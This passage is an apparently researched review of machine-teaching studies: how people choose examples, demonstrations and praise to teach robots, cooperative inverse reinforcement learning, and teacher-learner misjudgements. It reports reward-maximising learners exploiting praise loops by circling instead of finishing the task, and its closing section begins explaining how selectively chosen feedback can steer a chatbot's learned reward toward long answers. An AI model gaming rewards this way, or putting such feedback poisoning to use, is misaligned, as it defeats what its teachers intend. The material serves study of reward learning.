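All of these methods rely on a teacher who can calculate which examples or comparisons will help the learner most, which people usually can't do. In experiments, people choose what to show with the learner in mind, but they seldom find the best lesson.

### Starting with clear examples

To teach a cut-off to a consistent learner, a teacher needs only the closest example on each side of it. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, tested whether people teach this way. They gave 31 people photographs of everyday objects and asked them to teach a robot which objects someone can pick up with one hand. Each participant first arranged the photographs along a ruler by how easy the objects were to grasp, and wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each. The participant then held up photographs one at a time and told the robot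 about them, using as few as seemed necessary. The participants didn't know that the robot wasn't learning anything.

None of the 31 participants started near their own cut-off between graspable and not graspable. Twenty began with the object they had rated easiest to grasp, six with the hardest, and five with something else. They showed the robot about eight photographs on average. Fourteen started with clear examples of both kinds and generally moved towards the cut-off, and another 14 mostly went through the objects in order from one end. The remaining three showed only graspable objects. All three were among the 16 participants who were allowed to give the robot explanations in their own words; the other 15 could say only "graspable" or "not graspable". Khan and colleagues suspect that an explanation made negative examples seem unnecessary, but three people are weak evidence, because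 all three would be in that group about one time in eight even if the freedom to explain made no difference.

Most participants said they wanted to begin with clear examples. This could be good teaching if the learner doesn't know which feature matters. Suppose the teacher instead shows a heavy dictionary as graspable and a cat as not graspable. The two are close on the ruler but differ in many other ways, and the learner might conclude that the rule is about being alive.

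Khan and colleagues model a learner that picks a random cut-off on a single feature, from all the cut-offs that fit the examples. Each feature runs from 0 to 1, and the true cut-off is at 0.5 on the relevant one. After a positive example at a and a negative one at b, the learner's expected error is

[(a − ½)² + (½ − b)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)],

where c adds up the gaps between the two examples on all the irrelevant features. Such a gap is 1/3 on average, so with ten features, nine of them irrelevant, c is about 3. Two examples right at the boundary then leave an error of 50 per cent, because the learner almost certainly picks an irrelevant feature. The best pair, at 0.94 and 0.06, leaves an error of about 44 per cent. A wide gap helps because it leaves more cut-offs on the relevant feature for the learner to pick, although the benefit after two examples is small.

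As the teacher gives more examples, an irrelevant feature becomes unlikely to separate the positives from the negatives by chance. So c shrinks, and the teacher should choose examples closer to the boundary. The table shows this for ten features and equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

| Examples, including the newest pair | Average c | Best gap between the newest pair |
|---|---|---|
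| 2 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

If there are no irrelevant features, c is zero from the start and the best pair is right at the boundary. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) reports a test of this prediction that used lines instead of photographs, because lines have only one feature to learn about. This time 56 per cent of the teachers started at the boundary.

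This large increase from zero supports the explanation, but lines and photographs also differ in other ways, and 44 per cent of people still started elsewhere. The model does not explain the 14 people who worked along the ruler from one end, and it assumes that teachers ignore irrelevant features. Zhu points out that an ideal teacher would match the two examples on those features, for instance by showing two boxes that differ only in size, and would need no further examples.

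### How often people find a good lesson

Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, gave people a teaching task with a known best solution. Participants taught a program to recognise a type of face, such as an angry one, from drawings with 8 or 16 features that each had two versions. A face was angry if its brows and mouth had the right shape, whatever its other features. The best lesson is two angry faces that differ in every irrelevant feature, followed by one face for each relevant feature, with only that feature wrong. A rule about two features therefore takes four examples, and a rule about eight of the 16 features takes ten.

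Eighty people taught without advice, but Cakmak and Thomaz offered extra pay to whoever trained the best robot with the fewest examples. Another 80 received step-by-step instructions for the best lesson. In the last row of the table, the program counts as correct only if every rule that still fits the examples gives the right answer.

| | Without advice | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| People whose examples identified the rule | 17 of 80 | 41 of 80 |
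| People who gave a shortest possible lesson | 1 of 80 | 17 of 80 |
| Average accuracy after as many examples as the shortest lesson needs | 39% | 82% |

People who received no advice often changed one feature at a time. With 14 irrelevant features, this takes 14 extra faces to show what a single face could. The strategy might work well with a human pupil, who would have trouble noticing 14 changes at once. Cakmak and Thomaz say only that people taught this particular learner poorly. When asked about their strategy, 18 of the 80 participants described at least two steps of the best method.

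Instructions helped a lot, but 39 people still failed to identify the rule. Fifty-seven said they had no trouble with the instructions, although only 17 followed them perfectly, so at least 40 made mistakes without noticing. The hardest part was showing faces that were wrong in just one feature, because people had to restore the previous face each time and remember which features they had already changed. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that the person show only the two positive faces and then let the learner ask about one feature at a time, which takes no more examples than the best lesson.

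For many learners, nobody knows an efficient way to calculate the best lesson. Cakmak and Thomaz therefore also tried giving people a rule of thumb, which was to vary the positive examples as much as possible and choose negative examples that are almost positive. For the faces, this worked better than no advice but not as well as the instructions, partly because people didn't know how many examples to give.

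In another experiment, 40 people chose photographs to teach a program to recognise polar bears by colour. Those without advice tended to pick a few typical bears. Those given the rule of thumb chose more varied bears and more pictures of other animals in snow, and their learners were more accurate after five examples. By the end, both groups' learners were almost perfect, because there were only 50 photographs to choose from. Some people with the rule of thumb also chose a panda, which looks similar to a polar bear to people, but not when only colours are compared. They knew how the program compared pictures, but still relied partly on their own sense of similarity.

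Advice also helped when 40 people taught a program to recognise a mouse gesture, and Cakmak and Lopes found a similar benefit for people who chose demonstrations. Without advice, even simple learners can be hard to teach. In *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching*, Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues (2021) tried many learning algorithms before choosing two for a study with 800 people. They noticed that newcomers struggled at first with even the simplest.

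### Teachers and learners who reason about each other

People's choices may make more sense if they expect the learner to consider why they chose an example. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model this with probabilities. Let T(d | h) be the probability that a teacher shows the data d to convey the hypothesis h, and L(h | d) the probability that a learner gives to h after seeing d. The teacher prefers data that would make the learner believe h:

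T(d | h) = L(h | d)^α / Σ L(h | d′)^α,

where the sum is over all the data d′ that the teacher could show. The learner assumes that the teacher chooses this way, and updates its initial beliefs P(h) by Bayes' rule:

L(h | d) = T(d | h)P(h) / Σ T(d | h′)P(h′),

where the sum is over all hypotheses h′. The number α controls how strongly the teacher favours the best data. At zero the teacher chooses at random, and for very large α the teacher always picks the data that work best.

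Each equation depends on the other, so we can solve them by alternating between the two. In the example of the grass and the pavement, someone who isn't teaching is equally likely to take either if the grass is allowed, and always takes the pavement if it's forbidden. A robot that starts out considering "allowed" and "forbidden" equally likely, and then sees someone take the pavement, therefore gives "forbidden" a probability of 1/(1 + 1/2), or 2/3. The table continues the calculation with α = 1.

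| Round | Chance that the teacher walks on allowed grass | Robot's belief that grass is forbidden after seeing someone on the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 6/7 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 8/9 |

Both numbers approach 1. In the end, the teacher always walks on the grass if it's allowed, and the robot concludes that the grass is forbidden when the teacher walks on the pavement. The robot has learned from the absence of an example, just as the apprentice did when the mechanic pointed out only a working component.

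Shafto and colleagues tested the model in three experiments, with concepts based on rules, typical examples and causes. They report that it fit teachers' choices and learners' conclusions well. In an earlier experiment by Shafto and Goodman, people taught rectangles with a fixed number of examples, and their choices correlated strongly with the model's predictions.

However, a good fit doesn't mean that people find the best lesson. Cakmak and Thomaz point out that the rectangle experiment compared people with the best choice of a given type, such as the best two positive examples. It didn't test whether people would also think of the four negative examples that a consistent learner needs.

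### Showing and doing

The same model applies to demonstrations, with a path in place of the data and a reward function in place of the hypothesis. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) tested whether people act differently when they demonstrate a task than when they just do it.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. One group received a bonus for reaching the right goal. In the other group, each person's bonus depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves without knowing the goal. Some goals had two equally short routes, one of which was less informative because it also led towards another goal for part of the way. For two of the goals, each with three trials, people with a partner took the more informative route in an average of 1.82 of the three trials, compared with 1.05 for people without one.

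People also made gestures that the model didn't predict. On the way to the third goal, participants in the showing group changed direction repeatedly in 0.83 trials on average, compared with 0.26 for the others. Ho and colleagues suggest that people may have swerved to signal that they were heading directly for that goal.

The second experiment, with 58 people, was more like teaching a reward. White tiles were always safe, so crossing one revealed nothing. Orange, purple and cyan were each either safe or carried a two-point penalty, so crossing a purple tile suggested that purple was safe. People in the first group below earned points just for doing the task. Those in the second also earned the points another person scored on a different grid after watching them.

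| | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |
| Share of visits on coloured tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |

People who were showing the task took detours over safe colours and sometimes walked back and forth between them. A standard learning algorithm, which looks for the reward that makes a path most probable, came closer to the true reward with these paths than with paths from people who were just doing the task, even though it treated every path as ordinary behaviour. In later work, Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that pauses, repetitions and exaggerations can also carry meaning when actor and observer share an understanding that the actor means to convey something.

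In this experiment, a detour over safe tiles didn't lose any points, and both groups earned about the same in total. With a real robot, a detour takes time and effort, so people may be less willing to make one.

### When praise creates a loop

People who teach with praise and punishment could also have two aims. They might want to make the right behaviour worth more to the learner, as Zhang and colleagues' teacher did by choosing numbers for their effect on a table of values. Or they might just want to tell the learner which actions are right. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) devised a task in which these aims call for different feedback. Participants had to teach a virtual dog to follow a path into a house without going through the garden.

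| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | path | path | house |
| Middle | path | garden | garden |
| Bottom | start | garden | garden |

The feedback ranged from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to a few treats (1). Suppose a teacher praises every correct step, including any step out of the garden, and scolds the dog for being in the garden. The dog can then walk in a circle:

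| Step | Feedback | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Up the path | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Up the path | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| Right along the path | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Down into the garden | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Down within the garden | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left, back to the start | +0.5 | 1.0 |

Each lap earns 1 point. If the teacher gives treats for entering the house, going straight there earns 2.5 points and ends the exercise. A dog that maximizes its reward and has ten steps would do better to walk one lap first, for a total of 3.5 points. If it has unlimited time and discounts each later step by a factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth about 17 points and going straight home about 2.5, so it will never go home. A dog that takes the feedback as a message doesn't have this problem, because every response correctly indicates whether the step was right.

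The teacher can avoid the loop by rewarding only the last step, or by making the penalty for a wrong step at least as large as the reward for a right one. For example, the teacher could give each tile a number and base the feedback on the change in that number at each step. Without discounting, the rewards and penalties then cancel out over any lap.

In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on each possible step, with a different dog every time. The six steps of the circle earned 1.20 points on average, more than in the example. To check whether people thought such a loop would attract a dog, Ho and colleagues asked them whether a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises, the feedback in the example, to no feedback at all. Of the 39, 35 said it would. By a standard like this, 36 people gave feedback that made at least one loop worthwhile.

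The loops came from more than one style of teaching. Fifteen people mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step on the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could earn points by walking back and forth. In a second version with 80 people, loops were about as common when the scale used words as when it used physical treatment. Of the 40 people who gave degrees of praise and scolding, 35 created a loop, as did 36 of the 40 who used shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits.

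In three further experiments, with 180 people each, participants taught learners that responded to their feedback. Some learners tried to earn as much reward as possible, while others took feedback as a sign of which actions were right. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but had much more success getting the second kind to go into the house. The reward-maximising learners often stayed on the path and collected praise. In general, the better a learner was at maximising reward, the less likely it was to learn the task.

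In simulations, a teacher successfully taught all the reward-maximising learners by punishing steps backwards or into the garden and otherwise rewarding only the arrival at the house. But people didn't switch to this kind of feedback. They didn't reduce their praise for the correct early steps any more when a learner was exploiting it than when it wasn't, and in one experiment they gave slightly more of this praise to learners that planned ahead, which are especially good at finding loops.

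The results suggest that people mainly use praise and punishment as messages. Mott and Solomon (2025) likewise found that people think different types of punishment send different messages. When a recipient misunderstood which type of punishment they had received, people based their predictions of the recipient's future behaviour on what the recipient believed about the punishment.

### Feedback and the learner's progress

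Teachers may also respond differently to the same action as the learner improves. In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, 37 people taught a dog that improved over several days regardless of their feedback. Their ratings of the dog's ability closely tracked its actual performance, with an average correlation of 0.95. As the dog improved, they gave less praise for the correct early steps, but the six-step circle was still worth 0.67 points on the last day.

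The decline went further with 41 people and more days. After the dog performed perfectly for seven days in a row, the circle was worth only 0.19 points on average, which is not clearly different from zero. People still gave some praise for each correct step.

People praised a step less once the learner had mastered it, but the decline may have come from either mastery or repetition, since no comparison group taught a dog that stayed equally bad for just as long. In the experiments with responsive learners, day-to-day changes in praise didn't differ detectably between learners that took feedback as a message and those that exploited it, although the first kind learned the task much better.

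Cakmak and Thomaz's experiment with faces gives more direct evidence. Sixteen of the 80 people without advice said they tested the learner as part of their strategy, and some of them gave it an example only when it answered "Not sure". These people chose examples according to what the learner still didn't know, though the extra tests took time. They could do this without knowing how the learner worked, because its answers showed when it was unsure. The reward-maximising dogs gave no such answer, so their teachers would have had to work out from the circling alone that praise was the cause.

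## When teacher and learner misjudge each other

The dog that walked in circles treated praise as a reward to collect, but its teacher meant it as a message. Teaching can fail this way whenever the teacher or the learner misjudges the other.

### Why the best action isn't always the best lesson

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes teaching as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. When the person teaches by demonstration, they act first while the robot watches, and then the robot acts alone.

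In one of their examples, the person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. At first, it considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, and it assumes that the person simply makes whatever is worth most. The table shows what happens if θ is 0.49.

| Person makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
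|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person loses 0.02 by making one of each, but gains about 4.1 because the robot makes a better choice. The robot now believes θ is exactly 0.5, which is slightly wrong but leads it to the right action. Making one of each is the best lesson for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would have a reason to do it only if θ were exactly 0.5.

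Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated grid. The demonstrator steers the robot for half of the available time, after which the robot starts from a random position and steers itself. The "expert" demonstrator collects as much reward as possible. The "instructive" one chooses the path τ with the highest value of

w·Φ(τ) − κ|Φ_w − Φ(τ)|²,

where Φ(τ) adds up the features along the path, Φ_w contains the totals that the robot would expect on average from someone with weights w, and κ sets how much the lesson matters compared with the reward on the way.

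In a grid with two areas of high reward, the expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns little about the other. The instructive demonstrator visits both. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot lost less reward and estimated the weights more accurately after instructive demonstrations. This was true with three features and with ten, even though the robot treated every demonstration as an expert's.

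The robot did best when it expected the demonstrator to be good but imperfect. If it expected random behaviour, it could learn nothing from any path. If it expected perfection, many different rewards would lead it to expect the same path, so the demonstrator couldn't show it which reward was right.

### Reading too much into a choice

A robot that treats a demonstration as teaching can learn even more from it, but it may also infer a lesson the person didn't intend. Suppose that under reward A only red objects have value, and under reward B red and blue objects are equally valuable. The robot initially considers A and B equally likely, then sees a person pick a red object.

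An ordinary demonstrator with reward B picks red half the time, so a literal learner that sees red gives A a probability of 2/3, by the same calculation as in the grass and pavement example. An instructive teacher with reward B would always show blue, because blue rules out A. A pragmatic learner expects this, so it is certain of A when it sees red. That conclusion is wrong whenever the red choice came from an ordinary demonstrator with reward B. If the demonstrator then picks blue, the pragmatic learner finds that neither reward fits both choices.

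To see what this false certainty can cost, suppose the robot must now bring the person one of three boxes.

| Box | Worth under A | Worth under B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 red | 2 | 2 |
| 1 red, 4 blue | 1 | 5 |
| 6 blue | 0 | 6 |

After seeing blue, both learners bring the six blue objects. After seeing red, the pragmatic learner brings the two red ones, while the literal learner hedges with the mixed box. Averaged over the two rewards, the results are:

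| | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive teacher | 3.5 | 4 |
| Ordinary demonstrator | 3.25 | 3 |

The pragmatic learner does best with an instructive teacher and worst with an ordinary demonstrator. With an ordinary demonstrator, its expected value is 3, the same as for a robot that saw no demonstration.

Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairs come in this order in any game where person and robot share the same payoff, although some pairs may tie. The proof takes three steps:

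1. The pragmatic learner is the best possible partner for an instructive teacher, so the literal learner can't do better with that teacher.
2. An instructive teacher chooses actions with a literal learner in mind, and so does at least as well with one as an ordinary demonstrator does.
3. The literal learner is the best possible partner for an ordinary demonstrator, so the pragmatic learner can't do better with that person.

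A learner that mistakes a teacher for an ordinary demonstrator therefore never does worse than one that mistakes an ordinary demonstrator for a teacher. The proof assumes only that people do at least as well when teaching as when acting normally, not that they teach perfectly.

Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal assumption is safer when a robot doesn't know which kind of person it's dealing with. But they compare the two mistakes without considering how likely each one is. In the example with the boxes, if a share q of people are ordinary demonstrators, the literal learner averages 3.5 − 0.25q and the pragmatic learner averages 4 − q. The literal learner is better only if more than two thirds of people are ordinary demonstrators.

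### Testing the two assumptions on people

Milli and Dragan then tested both learners on the paths that people took in Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles, counting how often each learner's best guess out of eight possible rewards was the true one.

The pragmatic learner did worst with people who were just doing the task, as the theory predicts. But it also did slightly worse than the literal learner with people who were trying to teach, where the theory predicts it should do better. This difference wasn't statistically significant.

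The pragmatic learner did perform best when Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who behaved exactly as it expected. But only 70 per cent of the real people who were trying to teach fit the model of an instructive teacher better than the model of an ordinary demonstrator. When 30 per cent of the simulated teachers acted as ordinary demonstrators, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

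This explains only part of the result, because at 90 per cent the pragmatic learner would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan suspect that people also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified, and that these departures affect the pragmatic learner more.

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic learner by giving it a model of people that mixes ordinary and instructive behaviour. This model predicted people's paths much better, but the learner's guesses about the reward didn't improve.

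They also constructed an example in which a model that predicts behaviour better is worse for inferring rewards. Of nine demonstrations, three come from people with one reward and six from people with another. A third of each group give the same ambiguous demonstration. An accurate model assigns this demonstration the same probability under either reward, so a learner that starts undecided stays undecided. A less accurate model assigns it twice the probability under the second reward. This leads the learner to favour the second reward, which is correct in two of the three ambiguous cases.

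The less accurate model does better here because it compensates for the learner's mistaken starting belief that the rewards are equally likely, when the second is twice as common. With the right starting beliefs, the accurate model would have done just as well. The example still shows that designers can't choose a model of people by its predictive accuracy alone.

The evidence against pragmatic learners comes from one small set of paths in a simple grid. Counting how often a learner's best guess is right also does not measure the harm of false certainty. In the red-and-blue example, both learners guess A after red and B after blue, so with an ordinary demonstrator both are right 75 per cent of the time. They differ only in how confident they are, and therefore in which box they bring.

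### The case for pragmatic learners

A literal learner can miss information that a person would consider obvious. In an example from *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017), a person wants to make soup with a robot that thinks they are making salad. Both dishes need tomatoes and bread, but only the salad needs spinach. The person waits instead of adding spinach. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach to make this clear, so it helps with the soup. A literal robot sees the same actions but doesn't work out which dish the person wants.

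Fisac and colleagues computed how often a simulated person and robot would cook the right meal when there were four possible recipes. The literal robot worked with a person who acted as if the robot already knew the recipe, while the pragmatic robot worked with a person who took the robot's beliefs into account.

| Person's reliability | Ordinary person, literal robot | Instructive person, pragmatic robot |
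|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| No mistakes | 71% | 100% |

The benefit can be large, but it nearly disappears when the person is unreliable. The table includes only the two pairs in which the robot is right about the person, so it doesn't show how the pragmatic robot would do with an ordinary person, or how much of the improvement a literal robot would get from working with an instructive person. Fisac and colleagues also acknowledge that the person and robot may settle on different conventions.

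Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a faster way to compute such strategies and used it on larger problems. There too, the simulated person taught, the robot interpreted the person's actions as teaching, and the person got more reward. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) builds on this approach. Its robot assumes that a person chooses each action partly for its effect on a literal robot, and interprets the action accordingly.

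Current language models seem prone to the mistake that Milli and Dragan consider more dangerous. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models had to follow incomplete instructions, some from a speaker who didn't intend the listener to fill in the gaps from context. Even when feedback suggested that filling in the gaps was probably a mistake, Claude kept doing so in 92.4 per cent of cases, GPT in 79 per cent and Gemini in 70 per cent. The models reported less certainty about this speaker's incomplete instructions, however. The experiment tested only instructions, and models might treat demonstrations of a reward differently.

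### When the learner can't see what matters

The teacher can also be wrong about the learner. One common mistake is to assume that the learner notices the same features. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, give an example with five cells in a row:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

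The robot must move one cell left or right at every step, and it may start anywhere. The best policy is to go to the right end and then alternate between cells 4 and 5, which earns 0.75 per step on average. But suppose the learner's only feature is whether the robot is in the middle cell, and the learner tries to match how much time the teacher spends there. Going to the left end and alternating between cells 1 and 2 matches that time just as well, but earns −0.75 per step.

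The teacher can reduce the danger by demonstrating a behavior that earns less, such as going to the middle and then alternating between cells 3 and 4. This earns only 0.25 per step, but its mirror image earns −0.25, so the worst outcome is much less bad. The average outcome is no better, because this learner can't work out which end is which from any demonstration. If it is equally likely to copy the demonstration or its mirror image, it earns zero on average whichever behavior the teacher demonstrates.

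Haug and colleagues measure the problem by the *teaching risk*. Suppose the true weights w* have length 1, and let v be a vector of length 1 along which two policies' feature totals could differ without the learner seeing it. The teaching risk is the largest possible value of w*·v. If the learner perfectly matches what it can see of a demonstration, its policy's reward differs from the teacher's by at most the teaching risk times the distance between the two policies' full feature totals.

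In the row of cells, the teaching risk is 1, the highest possible value, because the only cell the learner recognises has no reward. If the teacher added a feature that shows which side of the middle the robot is on, the risk would fall to about 0.32. Adding a feature might mean installing a sensor on a robot, or pointing out something a person had overlooked.

When several features are available, Haug and colleagues suggest repeatedly adding the one that lowers the teaching risk most. In tests on random grids with 100 regions and 70 candidate features, this worked much better than adding features at random. It worked almost as well as simulating what the learner would do with each possible new feature, and was much faster. The teacher doesn't need to know the learner's algorithm, but does need to know which features the learner already has.

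The teaching risk measures only the worst case, and learners in these experiments often did well even when it was fairly high. They did best when later rewards counted nearly as much as immediate ones, because they could then do well by finding any good region, even a distant one.

### When the teacher misjudges how fast the learner learns

A teacher may know which features the learner uses but be wrong about its starting beliefs or how strongly it reacts to each example. Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, found that misjudging how strongly the learner reacts is much more dangerous than misjudging its starting beliefs.

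Their learner gives each concept a score and multiplies that score by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate, whenever an example contradicts the concept. It then picks a concept at random, with probability proportional to its score. If η is 1, a single contradiction eliminates a concept, as with a consistent learner.

Suppose the target and 1,000 wrong concepts start with equal scores, and every example contradicts all the wrong ones. A teacher who believes that η is 0.9 will stop after six examples, because the wrong concepts' total score should then be only a thousandth of the target's:

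1,000 × 0.1⁶ = 0.001.

If η is really 0.5, the wrong concepts' total score after six examples is still 1,000 × 0.5⁶, about 16 times the target's, so the learner picks a wrong concept 94 per cent of the time. A teacher who makes the opposite mistake, believing η is 0.5 when it's 0.9, gives 20 examples when six would have been enough.

A teacher's mistake about the learning rate grows with every example, whereas a mistake about the starting scores enters the calculation only once. Devidze and colleagues proved that if the teacher's estimate of each starting score is off by at most 50 per cent, the learner's final error is at most three times what the teacher intended. They also showed that however small the teacher's mistake about the learning rate, the learner's final error can in some cases be at least one half.

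In one test, simulated learners had to tell moths from butterflies in 160 pictures. They did well even when the teacher's estimates of their starting scores were off by as much as 80 per cent. But overestimating the learning rate could leave the learner with a high error, and underestimating it could make the lesson very long. It did little harm if the teacher had correct labels for only half the pictures, or a somewhat distorted idea of their features. This depends on having many similar pictures, since a teacher who lacks the few most informative examples may need far more of the others.

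Devidze and colleagues found that the learning rate matters mainly because the teacher uses it to decide when to stop. They suggest checking the learner's actual progress instead. In the example with 1,000 wrong concepts, a teacher who tested the learner after six examples would see that it was still usually wrong and keep teaching.

### Teaching by quizzing the learner

Sometimes the teacher doesn't know which concepts the learner is considering. Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Teaching a black-box learner* that such a teacher may have to show every example unless the learner gives some feedback.

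Suppose each item has three measurements. The positive items are (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1), and the negative items are the same with minus signs. The learner looks for a cut-off on only one measurement, but the teacher doesn't know which one.

If the learner uses the second measurement, the teacher needs to show only (2, 1, 3) and its negative, the items closest to zero on that measurement. If the teacher leaves out (2, 1, 3), this learner could put its cut-off at 1.5 and get that item wrong, because the other positive items have a 2 and a 3 there. Each of the other items is needed in the same way for some measurement, so a teacher who doesn't know which measurement the learner uses has to show all six. With 10,000 measurements, the same construction has 20,000 items, and this teacher has to show all of them, when two would be enough if it knew the measurement.

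A teacher who can quiz the learner needs far fewer. Dasgupta and colleagues assume that the learner always fits the examples it has seen and lets the teacher test its current rule. Their method works like this:

1. Give every item a small weight and a random threshold.
2. Test the learner on all the items and find the ones it gets wrong.
3. If the weights of those items add up to less than one, double them until they add up to at least one.
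4. Show the learner each item whose weight has now passed its threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the learner makes no mistakes.

The more often the learner gets an item wrong, the more likely the teacher is to add it to the lesson. In effect, the teacher solves a set-cover problem in which it sees each rival concept only when the learner adopts it.

If the smallest lesson has t examples, the expected number of examples is at most

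(1 + t log₂(2|X|)) · ln(|H|/δ),

where |X| is the number of items, |H| is the number of concepts the learner considers, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. For 20,000 items, a smallest lesson of two, up to 20,000 concepts and a 5 per cent chance of failure, this is about 410 examples.

The method saves examples, but the teacher has to test the learner repeatedly on all the items. This is easy with a program but impractical with a person. Some of the testing is unavoidable, because if the learner might be wrong about just one item, the teacher can't be sure of success without testing or showing every item.

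A learner can help by signalling when it's unsure, as Cakmak and Thomaz's program did. The teacher can then go through the items in random order and show only those on which the learner's remaining concepts disagree. When the concept is a cut-off on a line, the number of examples needed grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of items.

Dasgupta and colleagues used the first method to shrink training sets. From 4,000 artificial data points, it chose 19, and an SVM trained on those 19 came within one percentage point of its accuracy when trained on all 4,000. From 60,000 handwritten digits, the method chose 4,445.

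Quizzing can also help when teacher and learner use different features. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* proves that, in some of these cases, a teacher who uses "exams" to estimate the learner's state can teach it faster than random examples would.

### Letting the learner correct the teacher

The learner could also volunteer what it knows. Mirenzi and Admoni study this for a robot with several teachers. Suppose one member of a household teaches the robot where the forks go, and another later teaches it where the mugs go. If the first person then teaches it about mugs, the lesson is wasted.

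Mirenzi and Admoni call the gap between what the learner believes and what the teacher thinks it believes *teacher-model drift*, and they measure it in bits. If someone else's comparison rules out three quarters of the learner's remaining reward functions and the teacher misses it, the drift is two bits. A comparison that the teacher expects to provide two bits of information might then provide none, because the learner may already have ruled out every reward function it would eliminate.

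To prevent this, the robot makes an *understanding statement* before the teacher's turn. It shows two arrangements of the table and indicates which it believes is better. A true statement reduces the drift by as many bits as it removes from the teacher's outdated picture of the robot.

Mirenzi and Admoni compared two ways of choosing the statement. A "mean" statement summarises the robot's average belief, whoever the teacher is. To choose a targeted statement, the robot treats the teacher as a learner. It keeps track of what this teacher has shown and heard, then picks the statement that agrees with its own beliefs and would correct the most in the teacher's understanding.

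In a simulation, four teachers took turns of two comparisons each. The table shows how many comparisons the learner needed to reach the same accuracy as in the earlier experiment with an ideal teacher.

| Who chooses the comparisons | Per dimension | For 20 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| The learner | 1.6 | 32 |
| Teachers who miss each other's lessons | 1.1 | 22 |
| The same, with targeted statements | 0.95 | 19 |
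| Teachers who always know what the learner believes | 0.8 | 16 |

Drift reduced the teachers' advantage over the learner by more than a third, and targeted statements recovered about half of that loss. Mean statements, which summarize the learner's average belief, helped with ten dimensions but not with 20 or more. They rule out only rewards that point in a very different direction from that average, and the teacher has usually ruled those out already.

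Mirenzi and Admoni also asked 101 people to teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup. Each person took turns with a simulated teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot's final beliefs were closer to the true reward with targeted statements than with mean statements or none. The effects were small: 0.24 standard deviations of the within-person differences compared with mean statements, and 0.30 compared with none. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 62 per cent of people would do better with targeted statements than with none.

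The final beliefs also depend on the simulated teacher, who gave half the lessons and always knew what the robot believed. Mirenzi and Admoni therefore measured how much people reduced regret in their own turns. By this measure, targeted statements were still better than none, but not clearly better than mean statements. Tailoring the statement to the teacher may therefore matter less with people than in the simulation. To track what a teacher knows, the robot assumes that the person understands and remembers every statement and learns from their own comparisons exactly as the robot does.

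Statements like these might also expose a learner's mistakes. If a robot showed that it thought blue objects were worthless, someone who liked both colours could object. But Mirenzi and Admoni assume that teacher and robot use the same features. In Haug and colleagues' example, a robot that sees only the middle cell can't represent a belief about which end is better, so it can't state one.

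## How far false feedback can steer a learned reward

A teacher who understands how the learner learns can also teach it the wrong reward. The same calculations work for any target reward, including one that most people would reject.

### Selected, exaggerated and false feedback

Someone can mislead a learner without giving any false feedback. Suppose people want a chatbot's answers to be accurate and short, with a weight of 1 on accuracy and −0.2 on length. Someone who wants long answers gives feedback only on pairs in which one answer is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the other. People do prefer the longer answer in each pair, because 1 − 0.2 is above zero. But a learner that penalises large weights will give accuracy and length the same positive weight, because they always increase together in the data. It will then favour the longer of two equally accurate answers, when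 people would prefer the shorter one.

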